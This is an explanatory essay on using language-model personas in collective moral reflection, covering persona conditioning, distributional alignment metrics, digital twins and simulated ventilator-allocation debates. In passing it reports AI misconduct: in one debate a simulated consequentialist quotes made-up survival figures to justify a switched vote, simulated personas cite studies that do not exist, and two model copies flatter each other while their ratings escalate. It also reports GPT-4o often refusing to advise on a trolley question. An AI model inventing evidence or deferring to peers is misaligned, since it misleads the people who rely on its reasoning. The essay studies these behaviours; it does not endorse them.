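# Using a language model's many simulated perspectives in collective moral reflection

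## What does it mean to reflect morally with a model's many voices?

Collective moral reflection means people trying to work out together what is right. Hospital ethics committees do this, as do families deciding who will look after a grandparent. A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a vast body of human writing to continue whatever text it receives. Because that writing comes from so many kinds of people, the model can produce a passable speech in the voice of almost any of them. Some researchers now propose using such speeches in collective moral reflection.

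Suppose a hospital has too few ventilators for its patients. May its doctors take one from a patient who is getting worse and give it to a patient with better prospects? *Press Replay on Ethics*, from the Uehiro Oxford Institute, describes simulated committees that considered this question. A simulated intensive-care nurse accepted the practice because it saves more lives. A simulated Catholic bioethicist objected that it comes too close to intentional killing, and a simulated Kantian held that duty forbids removing a machine for someone else's gain.

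Language models wrote every line, including those of the nurse, the bioethicist and the Kantian, each time from a different description of the speaker. This description is called a persona, and the text the model writes from it is a simulated voice. A panel is several simulated voices on the same question. When nobody assigns a persona, the model answers in its default voice.

The committee members had read one another's speeches, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled comparison in *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment*. They generated 10,000 dilemmas in which a self-driving car must hit one group of people or another, and gave them to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, first with no persona and then with one-line personas. With no persona, the model leaned towards saving people of higher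 social status. It still did when told that it was a conservative person, but it leaned towards saving people of lower status when told that it was a progressive person.

Different personas do not always give different answers. In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) wrote personas for five moral theories and had a single model answer 657 dilemmas under each. In one dilemma, a driver has hit a deer, which is suffering, and a friend who knows how to kill it humanely is standing by. Every dilemma came in two forms. In one form of this dilemma, the friend waits for the driver's word, and the model is asked whether it would give it. In the other, the friend is about to act, and the model is asked whether it would stop the friend. A persona that wants the suffering to end has to answer yes to the first and no to the second. On 256 of the dilemmas, all five personas gave the same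 pair of answers. On 218, at least one persona consistently favored one outcome across both forms while another consistently favored the opposite. On the remaining 183, the answers varied, but no two personas consistently favored opposite outcomes.

### How one model yields many voices

A language model has no separate compartment for each character. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, to every fragment of a word). The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step. If $d$ is the persona, $q$ the question and $w_1, \dots, w_n$ the words of an answer, then the probability of that answer is

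$$P(w_1,\dots,w_n \mid d, q) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(w_t \mid d, q, w_1,\dots,w_{t-1}).$$

The persona appears in every factor, so changing it can change the probabilities at every word. Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 after the nurse's description and 0.2 after the bioethicist's. Both numbers come from the same model, and only the text before the question differs.

A line of description can move the odds so much because of pre-training, according to Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) in *The Persona Selection Model*. In this first and longest phase of training, a model learns to predict how documents continue. Suppose that in a story, Linda asks David for a job reference, not knowing that he wants the same job. To predict the next sentence well, a model needs some representation of what David wants. Similarly, keeping track of who is posting on a web forum helps a model predict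 the next post. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) adds that a person may write formally at work and casually to friends, but their underlying values persist, and inferring those values makes the next words easier to predict. A persona description gives the model that information at the start.

Researchers specify personas in different ways. Kim and colleagues used a single line. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) has one prompt that states a Reddit user's age and gender, and another that gives a score between −1 and 1 for each of age, gender and political leaning. Lee and colleagues told the model to reason strictly within one theory and not to use reasons from rival theories, so the Kantian, for example, could not appeal to consequences as a primary reason.

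The answers also depend on a setting called temperature, which controls how the software picks each word. At zero, which Lee and colleagues used, it always takes the most likely word. At higher settings it draws words at random according to their probabilities, as GPT-4o did in the work by Kim and colleagues. If "yes" has a probability of 0.55 under some persona, the model will answer yes every time at temperature zero, which hides how close to evenly split it was. A single run of one persona is therefore a small sample of what the model would say under that persona.

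### The default voice

After pre-training, developers train the model further so that it answers questions helpfully and declines harmful requests. On the account that Marks and colleagues give, this post-training refines one character out of the many the model can already simulate, a character they call the Assistant. The default voice is the Assistant's. (They are unsure how complete the account is, and in particular whether everything an AI system does comes from the character it plays.)

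Some evidence from inside the models supports this picture. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three openly available models play 275 roles, recorded the average internal activity for each role, and looked for the direction along which the roles differed most. In all three models, this direction ran from bards, ghosts and tricksters at one end to consultants, reviewers and analysts at the other. The default voice was almost at the far end of the consultants' side. In the one model whose pre-trained version they could also examine, nearly the same directions existed before post-training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) similarly reports that directions for character traits extracted early in pre-training still steer the finished model. So post-training seems mostly to select and adjust characters that the model learned in pre-training.

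A model's default voice may not be neutral or the average of everyone. In *Justice After Identity*, Neuman (2026) considers the hopeful possibility that a model might approach a "view from everywhere" because it has no class, race or childhood of its own but has absorbed the writing of people who do. He also offers more mundane explanations for its even-handed prose. It may reflect a statistical compromise among the positions in the training text, the norms of educated, English-language institutions, or post-training that rewarded the language of inclusion. We cannot tell which explanation is right from the wording of an answer.

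Giving a model a persona doesn't switch the default off either. Lu and colleagues found that models asked to be a lawyer or a researcher typically took on the work while still describing themselves as an AI. In *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) found a subtler carry-over. They took 131 relationship disputes from Reddit on which human raters had split, with an average of 3 on a scale from 1 (blame the narrator) to 5 (blame the others). GPT-4o with no persona averaged 2.86. They then sampled 500 personas that combined age, gender, country, class, ideology and personality. Ideology and personality moved the score most, but the average for every group of personas stayed below 3. Two of the other three models showed the same tilt, and Qwen3 was the exception. A panel of GPT-4o personas would have disagreed about how much to blame the narrator in these disputes, but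 every group would have leaned toward blaming the narrator on average.

### Reflective equilibrium

Many answers to one question amount to reflection only if there is some way of dealing with the conflicts among them. The leading account of such reflection in moral philosophy is reflective equilibrium, which John Rawls set out in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes it as adjusting moral judgments and principles to each other until they agree.

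The process starts from considered judgments, which a person makes under conditions favourable to getting them right. Rawls names three such conditions. The person must be able to judge well, which includes being reasonably well informed. They must have the opportunity to judge well, so they should not be frightened or upset. They must also want to reach the right answer, which someone who stands to gain or lose by it may not. A considered judgment can concern a single case or a broad standard. Rawls would also discard judgments that a person holds only hesitantly, but some philosophers disagree. Someone with far-right convictions may feel slightly drawn to equality, and it seems hasty to discard that inclination before reflection has begun.

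*The Human-AI Reflective Equilibrium*, an essay on aligning AI with human values, works through the standard example. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people. You judge that it would be right to divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person, but wrong to push a man into its path to stop it, though one person dies either way. The principle "save the greater number" fits the first judgment but contradicts the second. You can give up the second judgment, or you can amend the principle to "save the greater number, unless doing so uses a person merely as a means." The amended principle fits both judgments, because pushing the man uses him as a means of stopping the trolley, while diverting the trolley doesn't use the person on the side track that way.

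If you stop there, you have reached a narrow reflective equilibrium, in which a principle matches your initial judgments after some minor adjustments. To reach a wide one, you also have to consider rival principles, the arguments for and against each, and any other relevant theories, and you may have to give up any of your initial judgments. In the trolley case, one such argument draws on psychology. Perhaps the horror of pushing someone is an evolved response to violence at close quarters, as the philosopher Peter Singer has argued, and tells you nothing about right and wrong. If that persuades you, you drop the judgment about pushing and return to the simple principle. You might reply that the urge to save the greater number also has an evolutionary history, or that emotion is sometimes a good guide. Your conclusion is always provisional, since a new argument can reopen the question. Rawls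 doubted that anyone could ever examine all the principles and arguments that the wide form ideally requires.

That last difficulty is one reason simulated voices look attractive. A person reflecting alone soon runs out of objections to their own views, but a model can keep producing them. In the trolley example, though, one person held both judgments, felt the conflict between them and decided which to give up. In a panel, the conflicting judgments come from different voices, and it is not obvious whose equilibrium the panel would be looking for.

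### Three jobs for a simulated voice

A real committee could respond in three ways to the nurse's voice and its claim that reallocating ventilators saves more lives. It could judge whether the claim is a good argument, treat the claim as a sign of what intensive-care nurses think, or count the voice as a committee member whose view weighs in the outcome. A voice can be fit for one of these uses and useless for another.

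**Supplying arguments.** An argument is good or bad whoever makes it, so a voice that supplies arguments need not resemble any real person. It has to be relevant, raise something the others have missed, and be specific enough for someone to answer. Seo, Jang and colleagues' *Ethics Training Agents* (2026) describes a system in which three simulated voices join three engineering or science students to discuss the ethics of a new technology. When the team only told the model to adopt a deontological perspective (one that judges acts by duties and rules), its contributions were vague, so they wrote fuller characters. The deontologist became Hoon Park, a philosophy student with a background in political science who dwells on duties and worst cases. To check the characters, the team listed three ideas that each should raise at every stage and looked for them in trial discussions. The facts in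 an argument also have to be right, and the personas in the hospital simulation sometimes cited studies that do not exist. The human listener judges the arguments, and some systems are designed to support this. In Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues' *OmouAI* (2026), personas speaking as stakeholders, experts or devil's advocates put arguments about a policy into a shared structure, where the user can contest them, revise them or add others.

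A voice used as evidence of what people think should be judged by how closely it resembles them. If many nurses hold a muddled view, a voice that states a clear one has failed, even if a committee could learn from it. Neuman distinguishes three degrees of likeness. A voice may use a group's characteristic words and stories; it may match the group's average answers on a survey; or it may reproduce how members of the group trade one value against another, where they disagree among themselves, and how they respond when their own interests are at stake. Only the last, he argues, would justify treating the voice as a serious simulation of how people in that position reason. Testing for any of the three requires putting the same questions to people. Kim and colleagues could make this comparison because millions of people had already answered dilemmas of the same kind. The preference for saving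 higher-status people did not reverse in any of the human groups they compared, including progressives. GPT-4o's progressive voice did reverse it, so it was wrong about what progressives would choose, though it may still have raised a point about status worth hearing.

When a simulated voice takes part as a deliberator, its view counts towards the result. The hospital personas, for example, cast secret ballots. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) gives each of the five simulated participants in a group its own persona and instructs them to express the assigned positions naturally as their own views. A deliberator needs a position, and a voice can lack one. In the deer dilemma, a voice that answers no to both forms of the question has endorsed both killing the deer and sparing it. A deliberator should also change its mind for good reasons and not for bad ones. If the panel is looking for reflective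 equilibrium, the voice should contribute a considered judgment, and there is serious doubt about whether a simulated voice can have one.

A deliberator also needs standing, a claim to be counted. People affected by a decision have that claim regardless of how good their opinions are. For this reason, Neuman holds that a government that owes a community a consultation cannot meet that obligation by asking a model what the community would say. It is hard to see how a simulated voice would get such a claim. Anyone running the hospital simulation can edit the plain text files that contain the personas' commitments, and could give the committee a second nurse with a second vote by copying the nurse's file.

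## How are the voices made to match a population, and how is the match measured?

A simulated committee can be built to copy the real population, both in how many nurses it includes and in how many of them accept taking a ventilator from one patient to give it to another. If 30% of intensive-care nurses would object, 30% of the simulated nurses should object too. This target is demanding, and people who want a model to represent many views do not always aim for it.

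### Three kinds of pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three aims for a model. Overton pluralism means giving the whole range of reasonable answers to a question. An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. The name comes from the "Overton window", a political science term for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. Steerable pluralism means taking on one specified perspective, such as a culture or a moral theory, and answering faithfully from it. Distributional pluralism means giving each answer as often as a chosen population does.

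These aims can conflict. Suppose 90% of a town wants to keep its old trees and 10% wants to fell them to make room for housing. A reply with Overton pluralism sets out both positions, perhaps at equal length. A model that matches the town's distribution would favour felling in about ten of a hundred replies. Setting out a range of views can also give a fringe opinion the same standing as a well-supported one. Steering a model toward a broadly defined group can make the group's members seem more alike than they are. Matching a distribution reproduces harmful opinions as often as people hold them, and someone must first decide which population to match.

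A panel that only supplies arguments needs a wide range of views, while one that serves as evidence of a population's opinions needs to express each view about as often as the population does. In both cases, the voices must be faithful to their personas. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a voice isn't faithful just because its answers change with the persona. In the self-driving car dilemmas, for example, GPT-4o's answers changed when it took on a progressive persona, but they weren't faithful to that persona.

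### Ways to produce a voice

The easiest method is to describe a group in the prompt. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, tried three wordings. The first showed the model a survey question about party membership with "Democrat" already filled in, the second gave it a short biographical statement, and the third told it to pretend to be a Democrat. They tested nine models, all now obsolete, on poll questions that real Americans had answered. The descriptions brought most models' answers a little closer to those of the group described, but groups that a model had matched poorly remained poorly matched. One OpenAI model typically put over 99% of its probability on a single answer, so even when it chose the most common answer among Democrats, it gave almost no weight to the views of Democrats who disagreed.

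A description can also state someone's values. Garzon-Vico, Komalapati and colleagues (2026), in *Using Large Language Models to Construct Virtual Top Managers*, made voices for 25 real chief executives. Software first scored each executive's speeches, interviews and press coverage on care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. When the prompts contained these scores, the voices' answers to a moral questionnaire correlated with the scores at 0.60 or more on every dimension except authority. When the prompts contained only the texts, or only demographic facts, the answers matched the scores poorly. But the executives never took the questionnaire, so the high correlations show that the model followed the scores in its prompt, not whether those scores were right about the executives.

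If a group has answered similar questions before, the prompt can include its answers. To simulate Republicans' answers to a new climate question, for example, a researcher might show the model how Republicans split on five related ones. Researchers call this few-shot steering.

Fine-tuning goes further and changes the model itself, by training it on survey results. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, assembled 3,362 poll questions with the answers of many US subgroups, about 70,000 pairs of a group and its set of answers. Let $p_H(k)$ be the share of a group that gives answer $k$, and $p_\theta(k)$ the probability that the model gives it. Training reduces the penalty

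$$\sum_k p_H(k)\,\log\frac{p_H(k)}{p_\theta(k)},$$

which grows quickly when the model leaves very little probability on an answer that many people give. This cut the distance between the model's answers and people's by 32% to 46% compared with the best alternative methods, and the gains carried over to groups and surveys outside the training data.

Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, fine-tuned a very small model. It improved on new questions in the same domain, but its improvement on other topics depended on how closely they were related to that domain. A version trained on answers from the game show *Family Feud* also lost some of its ability to write creatively.

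These methods all simulate groups, but a simulation can also start from one real person. A synthetic respondent is a simulated voice that answers survey questions in place of a person. A digital twin is a synthetic respondent based on one real person's answers or interview. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 US adults for about two hours each about their lives and views on society. The same people took the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, twice, two weeks apart. The researchers then gave a model what one person had told them, except the answers it had to predict, and asked it to answer the survey as that person. The latest revision of the paper uses Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model from Anthropic.

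| What produced the answer | Share of survey answers that matched the person's own |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The sample's most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Model with a paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 59.7% |
| Model with demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Model with the person's other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Model with the interview | 69.4% |
| Model with both | 72.8% |
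| Smaller model with both, fine-tuned on other participants | 75.2% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

When the model was given a person's age, gender, race and politics, it predicted their answers about as well as it would have by choosing the most popular answer every time. The interview helped much more, and most of the benefit remained when the researchers randomly deleted 80% of each transcript (accuracy fell only to 67.1%). None of the richer material improved predictions of what people did in economic games played for real money.

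The first version of this paper became known for a more flattering figure, which *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) repeats: the interview-based simulations were 85% as accurate as people repeating their own answers. On the revised numbers the ratio is 69.4 to 79.5, or 87%. But giving everyone the most common answer would score 75% on the same scale, so much of that 87% requires no knowledge of the individual. (Three of the authors have since co-founded a company that develops such simulations.)

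A model that predicts most individuals' answers correctly can still misrepresent the population. If its mistakes all lean toward the popular answer, rare opinions disappear. In the demographic simulations by Park and colleagues, the answers had only 70% of the spread of people's answers. Using interviews and surveys together raised this to 87%.

### Measuring the distance

Researchers measure the match by comparing how people and the model divide their answers to a question. If people split 50%, 30% and 20% among three possible answers and the model splits 80%, 15% and 5%, the differences are 30, 15 and 15 percentage points, which add up to 60. Every point the model wrongly gives to one answer is missing from another, so this sum counts each error twice. Half the sum, 30 percentage points or 0.30, is the total variation distance. It ranges from 0, when the percentages are identical, to 1,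 when the people and the model have no answers in common.

This model raises the most common answer's share from half of the population to four-fifths, and cuts the share of another view from one in five to one in twenty. A researcher who looked only at the most common answer would still score the model as correct.

Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, use this distance to define distributional alignment, which is how closely the spread of a model's answers matches the spread in a given population. With $N_G$ groups and $N_Q$ questions, it is

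$$\mathcal{A} = \frac{\sum_{g,q} d(g,q)}{N_G\,N_Q}, \qquad d(g,q) = \tfrac12\sum_k |h_k - m_k|,$$

where $h_k$ is the share of group $g$ that gives answer $k$ to question $q$, and $m_k$ is the model's share. In words, it is the total variation distance averaged over all groups and questions. Somewhat confusingly, a lower number means better alignment.

If the distance is 0.30, the model's share for any answer, or any combination of answers, is off by at most 30 percentage points. Song and Hong (2026), in *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data*, apply this guarantee to the personas themselves. They compared a million synthetic Korean personas with the national register by sex, age and province. The distance was 0.018, so the share of any subgroup defined by those three facts was off by at most 1.8 percentage points. They also point out that the right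 mix of personas is only a precondition. Simulated 70-year-olds, for example, must also answer like real ones.

Total variation ignores the order of answers on a scale. Suppose everyone in a group trusts scientists "a great deal", while one model always answers "a fair amount" and another always answers "not at all". Both models are at distance 1 from the group, though the first model's answer is much nearer the truth. Santurkar and colleagues therefore used the Wasserstein distance, which also counts how many steps along the scale each misplaced answer would have to move. Suh and colleagues used it too, and found room for improvement even after fine-tuning. On one set of polls, fine-tuning reduced the distance for their largest model from 0.138 with its best prompt to 0.094. Two samples of real people from the same group would differ by about 0.031, and spreading the answers evenly over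 all the options would score 0.178.

### Describing opinions and acting them out

A model can express a group's opinions in more than one way, and the choice affects the score. Meister and colleagues compared three methods. They read off the probability the model gave to each answer letter, asked it to write 30 answers in a row as if 30 members of the group had replied, and asked it to state the percentages. The questions came from US polls, international surveys, and a new survey about 235 books, in which 346 people each said how likely they were to read 26 of them. The prompt gave either a persona alone or a persona with five example questions and the group's real answers.

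Stating the percentages worked best. Anthropic's Opus model of the time had an error of 0.226 this way and 0.325 when it wrote out individual answers, while GPT-4 had errors of 0.229 and 0.278. Across the five models, writing out answers raised the error by between 9% and 44%, which the paper calls the knowledge-to-simulation gap. Some of this gap may be noise, because even perfect random sampling would have an error of 0.115 with only 30 answers. But the raw probabilities involve no sampling, and they did worse still. GPT-4's error was 0.550 on them, compared with 0.363 for giving every option equal probability. GPT-4's problem was mostly overconfidence, as its error fell to 0.273 when the researchers mathematically flattened its probabilities.

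Some of that overconfidence seems to come from post-training. Sorensen and colleagues compared models before and after it, and in nearly every case the post-trained model's answers were further from people's. This makes sense if post-training rewards the reply raters like best, since the model is then not rewarded for giving the others.

Five example answers improved on a bare persona for every model except GPT-3.5. All the models did worse on the book survey than on the political polls, which suggests that a persona works best when a question directly concerns what the group is known for. The team also asked people to guess how each group had answered the US polls and the book survey. They scored 0.250 and GPT-4 scored 0.204, where lower is better. Beating people is a low standard, though, because people are poor at guessing what the other political party thinks, and their guesses would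 not be good enough to replace a survey.

The gap persists in newer models. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) tested three open ones on the World Values Survey, which covers 66 countries and regions. On 37% of the questions, the answer that a model estimated to be most common in a country differed from the one it was most likely to give when answering as someone from there. The two methods were about equally good at identifying the real most common answer. The estimated percentages matched the real answers better overall because of how they were spread across the options, though the spread was slightly too even.

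Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, found the same problem in a task that didn't involve opinions. They told a small model that a coin lands heads 0.5% of the time and asked it to flip the coin. The model gave heads a probability of 68%. Larger models did no better on a wider set of such tasks. Training aimed at this fault lowered the probability of heads to 4%. *BehaviorBench* (2026) reports an exception to the pattern, in that models trained on records of human behaviour tend to simulate individuals better than they describe populations.

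For most models, anyone assembling a panel would do better to ask the model what percentage of the population holds each position, then use an ordinary random-number generator to assign a position to each voice, much as Meister and colleagues recommend. The drawback is that each voice then argues for a position it was given, so its agreement or disagreement with the others adds no information beyond those percentages.

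### The gap on moral dilemmas

Most of this evidence comes from polls, but *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* makes the same kind of comparison using everyday moral problems, such as whether it is acceptable to refuse to pay for a brother's graduate school. The researchers took 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are in the wrong, and rewrote them so that models would be less likely to recognise the source. They had 51,776 human judgments, about 32 per dilemma, each with a verdict and a reason, and collected an equal number from the models.

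With only two possible verdicts, the total variation distance is the difference between the share of people who find the act acceptable and the share of model answers that call it acceptable. The best single models were off by 25 percentage points on average, and stating a commenter's age and gender in the prompt did no better. Mixing ten models' answers reduced the gap to 22 points. Models came close to the human split on dilemmas where nearly everyone agreed, but where people divided almost evenly, the mixture was off by about 30 points because each model's answers tended to cluster on one verdict.

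The models' reasons were also less varied than people's. The researchers sorted the reasons into 60 values, such as honesty, autonomy and child welfare. The ten values that appeared most often in the models' reasons made up 81.6% of all mentions there, compared with 35.2% for people's top ten. Nine of the ten values were the same on both lists, so the models' reasons were mainly missing the less common ones.

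To narrow the gap, the paper proposes Dynamic Moral Profiling, which gives each simulated judge a different set of values. The method first counts how often people invoke each of the 60 values across all dilemmas, which gives a set of overall frequencies $G_0$. Since people may appeal to different values when they argue about money and when they argue about children, it then fits separate frequencies for each topic $t$:

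$$G_t \sim \text{Dirichlet}(\alpha G_0), \qquad \alpha = 10.$$

A Dirichlet distribution is a probability distribution over ways of dividing up 100%. Here it keeps each topic's frequencies near the overall ones, and a larger $\alpha$ would keep them closer. For every human judgment on a dilemma, the method draws a few values from $G_t$ and weights them to form a profile. One simulated judge might receive child welfare at 0.5, honesty at 0.3 and autonomy at 0.2, and another might receive loyalty and fairness. The model then gives a verdict and a reason based on the profile, which does not include the verdicts people reached.

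The average gap fell from 22 points to 8, and from 31 to 5 on the most divided dilemmas. The paper's headline figure of a 64.3% improvement is the relative size of the fall from 22 to 8 (the published points are rounded), not the share of verdicts that now agree with people's. The profiles came from human comments on the same dilemmas, so the fairer test is on another 300 dilemmas that were not used to construct the values. The gap on those fell from 24 points to 11, an improvement of 54.2%.

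The models also drew on a wider range of values, with the share of the ten values they used most dropping to 51.3%. The change in their verdicts is more interesting, because the prompts told the models which values to use, and a model could have kept its usual verdict and justified it in new words. When the researchers replaced the 60 values with six broad moral foundations, such as care and loyalty, the advantage disappeared. This result and the poor performance of demographic facts in the work by Park and colleagues suggest that specific information about what someone cares about improves a voice more than their age or gender does. However, the population here is people who comment on an English-language advice forum.

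### Rare views in small panels

Suppose a model matched a population perfectly. A small panel could still leave people out. If a share $p$ of the population holds a view, then the chance that none of $n$ randomly drawn voices holds it is

$$(1-p)^n.$$

If 5% of people hold a view, the chance that a randomly drawn panel of 20 voices leaves it out is $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%. In another 38% of panels, exactly one voice holds the view. A panel would need 59 voices to have a 95% chance of including it.

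A model that exaggerates the majority makes panels much more likely to miss a minority view. In the invented example, 20% of the people held the smallest view, but only 5% of the model's answers expressed it. About 1% of 20-member panels drawn from the people would lack that view, compared with 36% of same-sized panels drawn from the model. The discussions in those panels would not reveal that a view was missing.

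The designer can reserve a seat for the rare view. This makes sense if the panel is meant to supply arguments, since a committee may only need to hear an objection stated clearly once. But the panel then no longer shows how common the view is, and any vote would have to be adjusted for the reserved seat.

### Same answers, different reasons

A simulated population could exactly match the percentage of people who object to a policy in a survey while giving every objector the wrong reason. For example, two nurses might say that doctors should not reallocate ventilators, one because she thinks it betrays a patient who trusted the hospital, and the other because she fears a lawsuit. If the law changes to protect hospital staff, the second nurse may change her answer, but the first will not.

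A model's answers can match a population's by coincidence. Liu and colleagues ranked 66 countries and regions by how closely one model's stated percentages fitted their answers, with no persona in the prompt. Mongolia came second, although the model had seen almost no Mongolian text. The model and the Mongolians matched because both spread their answers almost evenly over the options.

A model can accurately predict a person's answer without using that person's reasons. Park and colleagues give the example of a participant who mentions being enrolled in school. The model can infer that a full-time student probably has no job, and so no work supervisor. This is a good method for a factual question. But a model might similarly infer someone's view of abortion from how often they go to church, and churchgoing is not the argument that person would offer.

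*Whose Alignment?* (2026) tested models on decisions that organisations make, comparing both their answers and how they reached them. In one domain, models were about equally accurate even though they differed greatly in how well they followed the organisation's way of deciding. Multiple-choice surveys are especially likely to hide such differences because they don't collect reasons, and models sometimes express different opinions when they answer in their own words.

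For an opinion poll, it may not matter whether simulated people hold their views for the same reasons as the real people they represent. It matters in moral reflection, because people try to change one another's minds by giving reasons, and how a person responds to an argument depends on why they hold their view. If a simulated nurse gives the same answer as the real nurse but for a different reason, the two will find different arguments persuasive.

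## What happens when simulated voices debate a moral question?

*Simulating Ethics* (Zohny, 2025) introduces ADEPT, a program that stages debates between personas and keeps a full record of them. A simulated nurse on one ADEPT committee was willing to move ventilators between patients, but she opposed doing so when she sat on a slightly different committee.

### The ventilator debates

Each ADEPT persona is a text file with fixed headings for its guiding principle, the questions it tends to ask, how it reaches decisions, how it argues, and which arguments it must avoid. The Kantian, for example, may not justify harming someone by pointing to the overall benefits. The consequentialist, who judges acts only by their results, may appeal to rights only when respecting them has good results.

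Another file describes the case. A group of English hospitals expects 58 patients to need a ventilator within 72 hours, and has only 32 machines. The panel must recommend one of four rules:

1. Give ventilators to the patients with the best short-term survival scores, reassess every 48 hours, and reallocate a ventilator if its user's score falls too far.
2. Rank patients by the same score. If several tie for the last ventilator, hold a lottery, with an extra ticket for people from the most deprived areas and for front-line health staff.
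3. Allocate the ventilators once, by score, and never take one away for another patient's sake.
4. Follow rule 1, but add a point to the scores of essential workers.

Each of the six personas makes an opening statement and then a rebuttal. For every speech, the software sends the model (OpenAI's o3, at temperature 0.7) the persona's file, the case, the four rules and the debate so far. The personas then vote by secret ballot and give their reasons. Finally, the model writes a one-page summary as a neutral summariser.

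Zohny ran two debates. Both included a disability-rights advocate, an intensive-care nurse, a consequentialist and a virtue ethicist (who asks what a person of good character would do). The first also included a Catholic bioethicist and a care ethicist, who emphasises relationships and vulnerability. In the second, a Kantian and a legal adviser replaced those two.

| Rule | Votes in the first debate | Votes in the second debate |
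|---|---|---|
| 1. Reassess and reallocate | 2: nurse, consequentialist | 0 |
| 2. Lottery for ties | 4: disability-rights advocate, virtue ethicist, Catholic bioethicist, care ethicist | 4: disability-rights advocate, nurse, consequentialist, legal adviser |
| 3. Allocate once | 0 | 2: virtue ethicist, Kantian |
| 4. Extra point for essential workers | 0 | 0 |

Rule 2 won by four votes to two in both debates, but votes against taking a ventilator from one patient to give to another rose from four of six in the first to all six in the second. The personas took rule 2 to forbid such reallocation, although its text doesn't mention it. On that reading, rules 2 and 3 differ mainly in the lottery, so a vote for either counts as a vote against reallocation.

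Only three of the four continuing personas changed their votes after the new members joined, although according to the paper's abstract the new members changed the final positions of all four. The disability-rights advocate chose rule 2 both times, for much the same reasons. The nurse first valued the flexibility of rule 1, which could free a ventilator from a patient with almost no chance of recovery. In the second debate, she objected to a rule that could force staff to remove a ventilator from someone benefiting from it. The virtue ethicist first praised rule 2 for combining scientific rigour with concern for neighbours, then preferred rule 3 because it alone kept faith with the patient.

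The consequentialist's change is harder to defend. In the first debate, it estimated that rule 1 would save six to nine more people than rules without reallocation. In the second, it said that rule 2 would reduce the number of survivors by less than 2%, or about one person at most among 58 patients. It added that greater public trust, fewer lawsuits and fewer staff departures would more than make up for this loss. It gave no data or method for these figures, and Zohny calls the new reasoning "adaptively convenient". The persona was told to weigh expected benefits, and it responded by quoting numbers without doing a real calculation.

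### What one run per panel can show

Zohny suggests that the new members caused these changes, especially the legal adviser, who argued that English law does not support withdrawing treatment solely to give it to someone else. This is plausible, since the consequentialist's new list of drawbacks included litigation. However, Zohny reports only one run of each panel and acknowledges that two debates are too few to judge how consistent the results are. At a temperature of 0.7, the same six personas might vote differently if they repeated the debate.

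Suppose the nurse votes for rule 1 with probability $p$ and for rule 2 otherwise, no matter who else is on the panel. The chance that she votes differently in two runs is

$$2p(1-p).$$

If $p$ is 0.6, this probability is 48%. If all four continuing personas were this likely to change their votes, independently of one another, at least three would do so between two runs about 28% of the time, even if the new members had no influence. We don't know the real probabilities, but twenty or thirty runs of each panel would let us estimate them and check whether the two panels differ by more than repeated runs of the same panel do.

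The wording of the case may matter too. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (Himmelreich, 2026) re-examined a finding that GPT-4o gave fewer utilitarian answers to the trolley problem than a newer model designed to reason at length. The original prompt was phrased as "Should I...?", and GPT-4o often refused to give that kind of advice. When Himmelreich asked whether the act was morally permissible, all four models he tested converged on the utilitarian answer. Each ventilator debate used only one wording, so the debates show that these personas can produce such arguments and votes, but not how reliably.

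### Groups of identical models

Debate can shift answers even when every participant starts out the same. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) tested six models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3, alone and in groups. A model working alone read a dilemma and rated an act from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). In groups, two or three copies of the same model, with no persona beyond a name, discussed the dilemma for six rounds and tried to reach a consensus. Each copy then wrote a private reflection with a final rating. The team ran every trial three times.

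A high rating meant accepting harm to someone for the greater good. Groups gave higher ratings than lone models on personal dilemmas, in which someone inflicts the harm directly, such as by pushing a man in front of a trolley. Their ratings didn't differ significantly on impersonal dilemmas, such as whether to flip a switch that diverts the trolley.

To measure the shift, the researchers fitted a model of the ratings. Leaving out its terms for differences between dilemmas and repeats, it is

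$$\log\frac{P(Y>k)}{P(Y\le k)} = \beta G - \kappa_k,$$

where $Y$ is the rating, $k$ is any point on the scale, $G$ is 1 for a group and 0 for a lone model, and $\kappa_k$ sets the starting level. On personal dilemmas, $\beta$ was 0.594, which multiplies the odds of a rating above any given point by about 1.8. If a lone model had a 50% chance of giving a rating above 4, for example, a group member would have a 64% chance. The estimates for individual models ranged from 0.57 for GPT-4.1, where the shift was significant only in groups of three, to 1.65 for Gemma 3.

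In one published discussion, two copies of a language model raised their ratings as they discussed a wartime dilemma. An enemy doctor plans to kill one of a parent's two children in an experiment, and will kill both if the parent refuses to choose. The first copy rated choosing a child at 2. The second praised this analysis, stressed that the parent was acting under duress, and gave a 3. The first then moved to 4, the second moved to 5, and the first soon moved to 5 as well. After the opening turns, neither copy defended a low rating.

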